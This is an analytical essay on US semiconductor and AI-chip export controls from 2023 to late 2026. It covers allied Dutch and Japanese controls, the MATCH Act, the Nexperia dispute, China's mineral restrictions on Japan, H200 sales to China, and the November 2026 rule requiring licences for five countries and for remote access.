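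CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes the American decision to impose export controls first as a gamble. The United States could set back China's chip industry on its own for a while, but the policy would have backfired if Dutch and Japanese companies had replaced the lost American sales. The three governments reached a deal in late January 2023, which Madhani (2023) reported from an unnamed source before any of them had announced it. Some officials told CSIS that it was more of an "understanding" than a deal.

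Neither Japan nor the Netherlands publicly attributed its new rules to a deal with Washington. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament in March 2023 about controls on DUV machines without mentioning the United States, Japan or China. Japan controlled exports of 23 types of equipment from that July, and its trade minister said the country had no particular target in mind. The Japanese rules therefore require a licence whatever the destination. CSIS thinks both governments avoided naming China to make retaliation less likely.

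American pressure was only one reason for the controls. The Dutch letter listed three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of weapons and other harmful uses, avoiding unwanted long-term dependencies, and preserving the country's technological lead. Washington had similar aims, and CoCom's members had also cooperated best on goods with clear military value.

### Exemptions for allies with their own controls

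In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended American jurisdiction to many chipmaking tools made abroad. It used the foreign direct product rule, which already covered nearly every advanced chip. BIS (2024) reasoned that a chipmaking machine itself contains chips, so a Dutch or Japanese machine could come under American law because of a small component inside it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then exempted most sales from 33 friendly countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which it lists in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. The exemption does not cover companies with Chinese parents. Another exemption covers countries that adopt equivalent controls. The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce further controls of their own in exchange, according to its memo *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*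 (2024).

The list of governments exempt from the tool rule differs from the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published six weeks later. Poland is exempt from the tool rule, but the Diffusion Rule put it in the middle tier for chips. South Korea and Taiwan were in the top tier but are not on the exemption list. BIS said the exempt governments belonged to international control arrangements and had the legal power to impose their own restrictions on the tools, so the list is a poor guide to how much Washington values an ally.

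The Dutch had already found that they could regain control over a US restriction by adopting it themselves. Washington had claimed authority over exports of two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i. In September 2024 the Netherlands widened its own controls to include them, and Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* reports that ASML would then apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) said that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban".

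### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would largely remove that discretion. Allies that make chipmaking tools would have 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to match American restrictions. They would have to refuse sales of the most important tools to anyone in China and nearly all sales to listed factories. Foreign-owned factories already operating in China would mostly be exempt.

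If an ally missed the deadline, BIS would have to take jurisdiction over its tools, cut off the American components they need, or both. BIS could lift these measures once the ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days if the ally then relaxed its controls.

The bill also covers servicing, including repairs, training and software updates. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so ending service would affect machines that China has already bought, which a ban on new sales would not.

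*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had discussed the MATCH Act in Washington in June and came away mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

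Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, says in Capitol Releases that American restrictions are stricter than the allies' and that this "puts American companies last". He has a point, since an American toolmaker can lose a Chinese order to a foreign competitor, which also weakens the control. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replies that tighter limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. NVIDIA made a similar argument about chips.

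In 1982 European governments ordered their companies to defy similar American claims over the Siberian pipeline. That would be harder now because, although the Dutch government could order ASML to deliver a machine, ASML could not easily build the next one without American parts.

### The Nexperia dispute

China's first response to the 2023 controls was mostly verbal. It complained formally to the Netherlands, and its ambassador there warned that China "won't just swallow this". In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their order, Beijing announced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, but these applied to buyers everywhere. Its harsher measures against the two allies came later:

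| Chinese measure | Date | Reason given or apparent | Link to chip policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to the Netherlands and Japan | 2023 | Controls on chipmaking tools | Direct |
| Block on Nexperia's exports from China | October 2025 | Dutch intervention in a Chinese-owned company | Partial |
| Ban on dual-use exports to Japan | January 2026 | Remarks about defending Taiwan | None stated |
| Export bans on 20 Japanese entities | June 2026 | Japanese "re-militarization" | None stated |

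Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips in bulk for cars, phones and solar panels. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, placed Nexperia under state supervision, using the 1952 Goods Availability Act for the first time. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accused the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, assets and technology to a foreign entity. Zhang denies wrongdoing. In October, in a case brought by members of Nexperia's own board, an Amsterdam court suspended him and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

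China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), this stalled European car production lines for several weeks, although the chips were far less advanced than those in an AI data centre.

Washington had blacklisted Nexperia around the time the case first came to court, but DutchNews.nl reports that the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The American rules therefore probably helped cause the crisis. But China imposed its measure in response to the Dutch intervention in the company, an intervention that had nothing to do with ASML's exports.

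Washington and Beijing settled the immediate problem. The Republic reports that Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, and their trade deal included a Chinese commitment to resume supplies. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. The Netherlands benefited from American bargaining power, but the deal could have left the Dutch out.

Nexperia remains split. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries. The $1.18 billion in one-off losses equals more than half of its 2025 revenue of $2.04 billion. Wingtech has sued in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three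 others.

In November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the business and to withdraw its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials are looking for buyers for a stake.

### China's mineral controls on Japan

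Japan has faced more lasting pressure. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. On 6 January 2026 China tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan, and its commerce ministry gave her remarks as the reason (MOFCOM, 2026). Ryall (2026) also traces the dispute to her remarks.

The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) describes how interrupted supplies of tungsten and of rare earths for magnets hurt carmakers, among others. In June, China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) reported a complete ban on exports to 20 Japanese entities and closer scrutiny of 20 more. According to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*, the stalled items were mainly related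 to defence.

The timing supports Beijing's account, though a government's stated reason can be a pretext. Japan's tool controls had been in force for more than two years before the shipments slowed. The Netherlands had adopted similar controls, yet China aimed the January ban only at Japan. If chip policy were the main grievance, China would probably have treated the two countries more similarly.

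Japan's losses still matter to the American chip system because Japanese toolmakers and carmakers need Chinese minerals. In early December, 유 (2026) reported in *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태* that a panel of 12, including former senior officials, had warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths among industries. In October, the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked the United States to press China over a possible shortage of the rare earth yttrium. Beijing defended the controls in response, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

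### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to make the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI equipment less dependent on countries that might cut it off. Japan, Britain, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. The department said the group "is not about isolating others", according to the Tribune. India joined later, and by June 2026 the group had 24 members, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

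The State Department had always presented Pax Silica as being more about AI than semiconductors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Indian media nonetheless described it as a semiconductor club, and some commentators expected its members to control chokepoints in the supply chain. Its practical offers are modest. Members get "concierge" help buying American AI products, and a planned scheme called Pax Pass is for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration on regulatory policy, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*.

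The Commerce Department separately runs the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages of American chips and the models and software that run on them. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* says foreign companies appear to be ineligible, although some firms had suggested admitting trusted foreign companies. Allies can therefore buy these packages, but their companies apparently cannot help supply them, which makes the programme less attractive to countries that want an AI industry.

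Neither scheme is known to bind anyone or to guarantee any quantity of chips. An encyclopedia article, *Pax Silica*, describes the founding declaration as non-binding, and the text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* opens by affirming a "shared commitment". Concierge help does not replace a BIS licence, so Washington can still refuse any sale and keeps its leverage. Partners promise little, and they get little in return that would reassure them in a crisis.

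### H200 chips for China

In January 2026, five weeks after the launch of Pax Silica, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that made it possible to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. The rule requires testing, gives American customers priority, and restricts who may use the chips. Buyers may not give military or blacklisted users access, even remotely. If a buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass on models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

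The cap on shipments to China is half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, which leaves room for large sales. Once NVIDIA had shipped 99,800 H200s in the United States, it could seek licences to send 49,900 to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let all of Poland import that many H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, under ordinary licences in three years. NVIDIA's American customers have almost certainly bought far more than 99,800 H200s.

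The rule gave the Netherlands and Japan a reason to fear abandonment. They had accepted losses to help keep China from making advanced chips, and they still bear those losses. But a Chinese company that cannot make such chips, partly because ASML is barred from selling it the necessary machines, can now ask to buy the chips from NVIDIA, an American company, which would gain the sale. The MATCH Act, introduced three months later, would increase the allies' losses.

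There is no clear public record of an allied government protesting the January rule, and the Dutch complaints were about the bill. The fear of abandonment is therefore inferred from the allies' position. They would have reason to worry that Washington feels free to trade away its restrictions on China while they have to keep theirs.

There is a strategic case for restricting chipmaking tools more strictly than chips. China has to keep buying H200s, and BIS can refuse the next order, but a lithography machine lets China make its own chips for years. BIS also kept the best chips under a presumption of denial. These points support the American policy as a whole, but they do not compensate ASML.

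### Chip controls and the danger of war over Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Some people argue that cutting China off from those chips makes an attack more likely. As long as Chinese companies depend on Taiwan's factories, a war would destroy their own supply. If a closed bloc of American allies already denies them the chips, China loses less by fighting and harms its rivals more.

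The political scientist Dale Copeland argues more generally in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade encourages peace when a state expects the trade to continue, but can encourage war when it expects to be cut off. The best-known example is Japan in 1941. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil, and in the months after Washington cut off the supply, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

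Opponents reply that controls make war less attractive by slowing China's military use of AI, and that allies who all need Taiwan's chips have more reason to help defend it. Controls could make war more or less likely, because they reduce what China would lose by cutting itself off from Taiwanese chips but also weaken its military. As an invented example, suppose China's leaders value taking Taiwan at 60 and expect losses of 70 from a war, including 20 from losing Taiwanese chips. They would not invade. If a bloc has already cut off the chips, the expected losses fall to 50 and they would invade. But if the same controls weaken China's forces enough to add 15 to the expected losses, the total rises to 65 and they would not invade.

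Taiwan's chip factories would be harder for China to use after an invasion than captured oil wells were for Japan in the Second World War. Japan could pump oil from the wells, although damage slowed production, but a captured chip factory would soon stop without foreign parts, materials and engineers. China could still hope to deny the factories to others. But it claimed Taiwan decades before the island made advanced chips, so chips are at most an additional motive for an invasion.

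Beijing's treatment of Japan also suggests that it cares more about sovereignty than about chip controls. It answered one remark about defending Taiwan with a year of mineral restrictions, whereas it had answered Japan's 2023 tool controls mainly with threats. But trade measures are a weak guide to decisions about war. Four years of controls without an attack don't prove much either, because China could still rent chips abroad, smuggle them and, from 2026, apply to buy H200s. By Copeland's reasoning, the January rule may have reduced the danger by giving China some hope of future trade. The argument that controls could provoke an attack would carry more weight if Washington ended H200 sales and forced its allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines.

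Part of the danger for Japan is entrapment. American forces based there would probably take part in a war over Taiwan, and China might attack the bases whatever Tokyo decided. Takaichi's remarks suggest that she sees Taiwan's defence as a Japanese interest too. If so, Japan would be entrapped only in Snyder's wider sense.

### European hedging

European governments are trying to depend less on both powers. After the Nexperia affair the Dutch government called for a second EU Chips Act, to follow an earlier programme worth about $47 billion, and said Europe should reduce "high-risk" dependencies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

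A gigafactory would give Europe some protection against Washington, because a European operator would own the chips instead of renting them from an American company. But most of the chips would probably still be American, so Europe would depend on Washington again when it needed to replace them. Europe's best protection may be ASML, because American chip companies need its machines and cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else.

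## The November 2026 rule on five countries and remote access

Companies in Japan and most of Europe can still buy AI chips without an American licence. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required one for companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless they have an American parent. The rule also requires a licence for any foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. It is an interim rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

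The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule but says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such an arrangement.

### Licences for five countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the choice of the five countries by citing their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The secretary of commerce can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

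The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. The seller must report these sales, and Stan says the reports are monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German company building there has to apply.

The rule would have covered the best-known smuggling cases. Supermicro's unnamed customer, Aperia and Megaspeed were all Southeast Asian companies, so BIS could have examined their orders before the servers left the factory. BIS would still have had to detect false statements about who would use the servers, which Japanese officials failed to do with Toshiba Machine. The exclusion for American buyers also rests on the assumption that they are more honest, although Hao Global, which admitted its part in smuggling, was American. American courts can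 at least punish such a company directly.

Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for the country under the export rules. It may also blacklist the companies involved. Import restrictions would hurt even a country that wants few chips, because they would threaten its sales to American customers. Congress threatened Toshiba's American sales in the same way.

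The rule also restores the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced them with a worldwide requirement, so BIS had to reinstate them when it repealed that rule. The exclusion for American buyers covers only the five new countries, so Amazon needs a licence to put advanced chips in Saudi Arabia, which is in D:4, but not in Malaysia.

### How BIS extended its control to rented computing

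BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its jurisdiction. It issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The new rule mostly leaves that opinion in place and controls the chips instead. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies from Group D:5 or Macau. The rule classifies a customer by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

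The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, because export law can treat a change in how a chip is used as a transfer, even if the chip does not move. According to Morrison Foerster, the operator then needs a licence whether or not it took part in the original sale. The usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply, so the rule covers a server built in Taiwan around one controlled chip.

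BIS expects sellers and operators to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It will consider licence applications case by case, a looser standard than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to buy the chips. A Chinese developer with an office in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of getting approval to rent a cluster there than to buy one.

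The control seems to apply only to chips used outside the United States. BIS describes its purpose as controlling computing in foreign data centres, and the licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is using chips that were never exported. The US government can monitor an American site more easily, but the company gets the same computing power.

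### The threshold in chips

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, 15,832, so the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can provide up to 757 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS gives AMD's MI325X a score below 21,000, so it would take at least 572 of them to cross the threshold. NVIDIA's newer GB300 is nearly four times as powerful as an H100 by the CSIS conversion, and about 200 are enough. NVIDIA puts 72 of them in a rack, so a customer can reach the threshold with three racks.

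These are small numbers for AI developers. At peak speed, 757 H200s would need about five months for a training run of 10^25 operations and more than four years for one of 10^26. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single small buyer import more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence. Because the threshold is fixed in TPP, it will take fewer chips of each new generation to reach it.

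The threshold applies to each data centre, so operators could otherwise avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites. BIS therefore adds together the computing in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a Japanese company rents a Chinese customer 500 H200s in Osaka and 500 in Tokyo, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. But if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the company needs a licence, even though Japan is one of America's closest allies and the company could buy the chips freely.

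If the two sites are separate, the customer can use both without a licence, and could also rent from several other operators. Scattered clusters are little use for training one large model, but they can run models that answer users' questions, or many small experiments. The rule therefore restricts training more than everyday use. This matches BIS's concern about advanced models but leaves Chinese companies some room to serve customers outside China.

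The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media apps show each user. BIS says they do not pose the same threat. But they run on the same kinds of chips as language models, and some of China's largest internet companies work on both. An operator that rents 10,000 chips to such a company for recommendations would need a way to tell if the company began training a language model on them. American inspectors had the same difficulty with fast computers in the 1990s.

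### The 90-day deadline

Many data centres were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Chips on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect had a 30-day grace period if they met certain conditions.

The threat applies only to future shipments. An operator that wants to keep expanding will probably drop its Chinese customers or apply for a licence, but one that has all the chips it needs may carry on without doing either. Morrison Foerster also has doubts about BIS's view of some earlier deployments, and an operator that believes its contracts were legal may be more willing to challenge the deadline.

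### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS promised in May 2025 to repeal the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule repeals most of it. It removes the country caps, several licence exceptions and the special control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts remain: a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. BIS therefore dropped the licence requirement for most of the world but kept the legal reach to impose one again.

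The November rule also tightened an existing rule for chip factories. A factory that makes or packages advanced chips must presume that they are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A Malaysian company that responded to the new requirement by designing its own processor could therefore find it harder to get it made in Taiwan.

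### The new map of access

The Clinton administration's tiers mainly depended on where a computer was going. The Diffusion Rule added the headquarters of the company buying the chips, and the November rule adds the headquarters of the companies that rent them.

The table shows the first two for four countries. It is based on the assumption that the UAE's July 2026 arrangement continues, because BIS's summary and Morrison Foerster's overview mention no change to it.

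| Location of the chips | American buyer | Local buyer | Chinese-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Singapore | No licence, but the seller reports the sale | Licence | Licence |
| UAE | No licence for eight named companies; licence for others | No licence for government agencies, G42 and Core42; licence for others | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence | Licence |

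In all four countries, an operator also needs a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

Poland has gained the most since January 2025. BIS had put it in the middle tier, but it can now buy chips as freely as Germany. A Polish cloud company can also put its data centre in Germany, where the Diffusion Rule's caps would still have applied to it. But it needs a licence to build in Singapore, and an American competitor does not.

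These countries no longer fit a simple ranking. G42 can buy chips more easily than any Singaporean company, but a small Emirati company is no better off than a small Singaporean one. An American cloud company that is not among the eight named for the UAE can build without a licence in Singapore but not in Abu Dhabi.

American ownership is the most consistent advantage. BIS told G42 to become an American company if it wanted to keep its privileges, and a Singaporean data-centre company could avoid the new licence requirement by selling itself to an American one. If many companies do this, Washington will gain more lasting control over computing in Southeast Asia, but it will also have more American property there to worry about.

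### Responses in Southeast Asia

Singapore's government responded within a day, calling the country "a trusted international business hub" and saying it was asking American officials for details, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, spoke to the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, and met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November. CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access".

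Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies use chips in Singapore (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He also argued that the burden would be manageable because most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries (CNA, 2026, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*). This agrees with the earlier figures that put shipments to Singapore at 1–2% of NVIDIA's revenue. The licence requirement will probably be a greater burden for Malaysia, which has far more planned data-centre capacity.

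Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case involving Supermicro (Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If so, Washington penalised Singapore for weak control of the chip trade after withholding evidence that would have helped. The Justice Department may have held back because it was preparing its own prosecutions.

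Malaysia's trade ministry was already checking whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported chips. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared and would check data centres more closely. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment", she said. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without their AI chips.

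None of these reactions resembles Europe's defiance over the Siberian pipeline. The four governments want American chips for data centres that companies are still building, and they would lose future supply in a quarrel. But cooperating is also risky, because under the rule companies in their countries are expected to turn away Chinese customers. China is a major trading partner for the region, and it stopped exports by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, after the Dutch government intervened in the firm. A government that enforces the American rule too visibly could be drawn into an economic dispute with Beijing that it has tried to avoid.

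Data-centre companies were more cautious. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, pointed out that it was "still an interim rule". Digital Realty can get chips in the five countries without a licence, but like everyone else it would need one to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

### Effects on Chinese developers and on Congress

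Chinese developers that rent abroad could lose access to large clusters in February. The harm to them depends on how much they rent, which nobody has measured. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million H100 equivalents for China includes rented computing, without a separate figure for it. If a tenth was rented, a complete cut-off would remove 270,000 H100 equivalents, less than half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had supplied. If a third was rented, the loss would be 900,000, more than Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling.

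The actual loss will be smaller, because BIS may grant licences and the exemption for recommender systems will keep some clusters available. Developers can also apply to buy H200s, use Huawei's chips or turn to smugglers. Developers with the largest training runs have the fewest good substitutes, since they need thousands of linked chips at one site. Smuggled chips could become more valuable as renting becomes harder, so the rule may encourage the diversion that its licence requirements are meant to reduce.

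House Republicans who had long wanted the change were pleased. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the newest chips, but in January BIS had made it possible to sell China the H200, so a Chinese company could apply to buy the same chip that the new rule stops it from freely renting.

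The government can withdraw a rule quickly, and some members of Congress want restrictions in law. The MATCH Act would force allies to copy American controls on chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Neither bill directly covers rented computing. Each will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

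### Why Singapore needs licences and G42 does not

Four months before it listed Singapore, BIS moved the UAE into the same country group as Japan and Germany. The risk of chips being diverted explains part of the difference. Several smuggling investigations focus on Singaporean companies, and Singapore's courts are trying people for lying about servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody has publicly accused the UAE's G42 of diverting American chips, and its data centres are few and large, so inspectors can check them more easily.

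The UAE looks much worse if BIS is judging the risk that technology will reach China by any route. American intelligence reportedly found that G42 had passed on know-how that helped China extend the range of its missiles. The allegation dates from before G42 gave up Huawei, but BIS has kept licence requirements on other countries over less. When it promoted the UAE, it emphasised the country's help in the Iran war and its investments more than its export controls.

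Singapore's political value also seems to have kept it off the list for a while. It is home to about 6,000 American companies and was among the first to join Pax Silica. According to a Semafor report cited in Stan (2026), *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off listing it several times until his department came under criticism. The Megaspeed affair and the resignation of NVIDIA's chief executive followed. Just before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Leaving Singapore off the list had become politically harder by November, although evidence of diversion had been available since 2025, when Singapore charged the first three men and NVIDIA stopped supplying Megaspeed.

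Neither explanation accounts for all five countries. Thailand and Brazil are on the list even though Thailand is a US treaty ally and Brazil belongs to the Rio Treaty, a defence pact for the Americas. But no Brazilian company features in the best-known smuggling cases, and BIS's summary contains no separate evidence about Brazil. The most likely explanation is that diversion made countries candidates for the list, and their usefulness to Washington affected when BIS acted and whether it granted exceptions.

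The UAE had far more to offer than Singapore. It promised over $1 trillion of investment, helped in a war and offered to let American officials monitor its data centres. Singapore offered to help with checks only after BIS had listed it. CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026) reports that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who had defended the UAE's access before Congress, said he was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation. The praise came two weeks after the restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026), but Singapore remained on the list.

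Washington's next requests would help distinguish between the two explanations. If it exempts Singaporean companies that accept inspections and identify their customers, diversion is probably its main concern. If it instead exempts companies that promise to invest in the United States, Singapore will have obtained exemptions in much the same way as the UAE.
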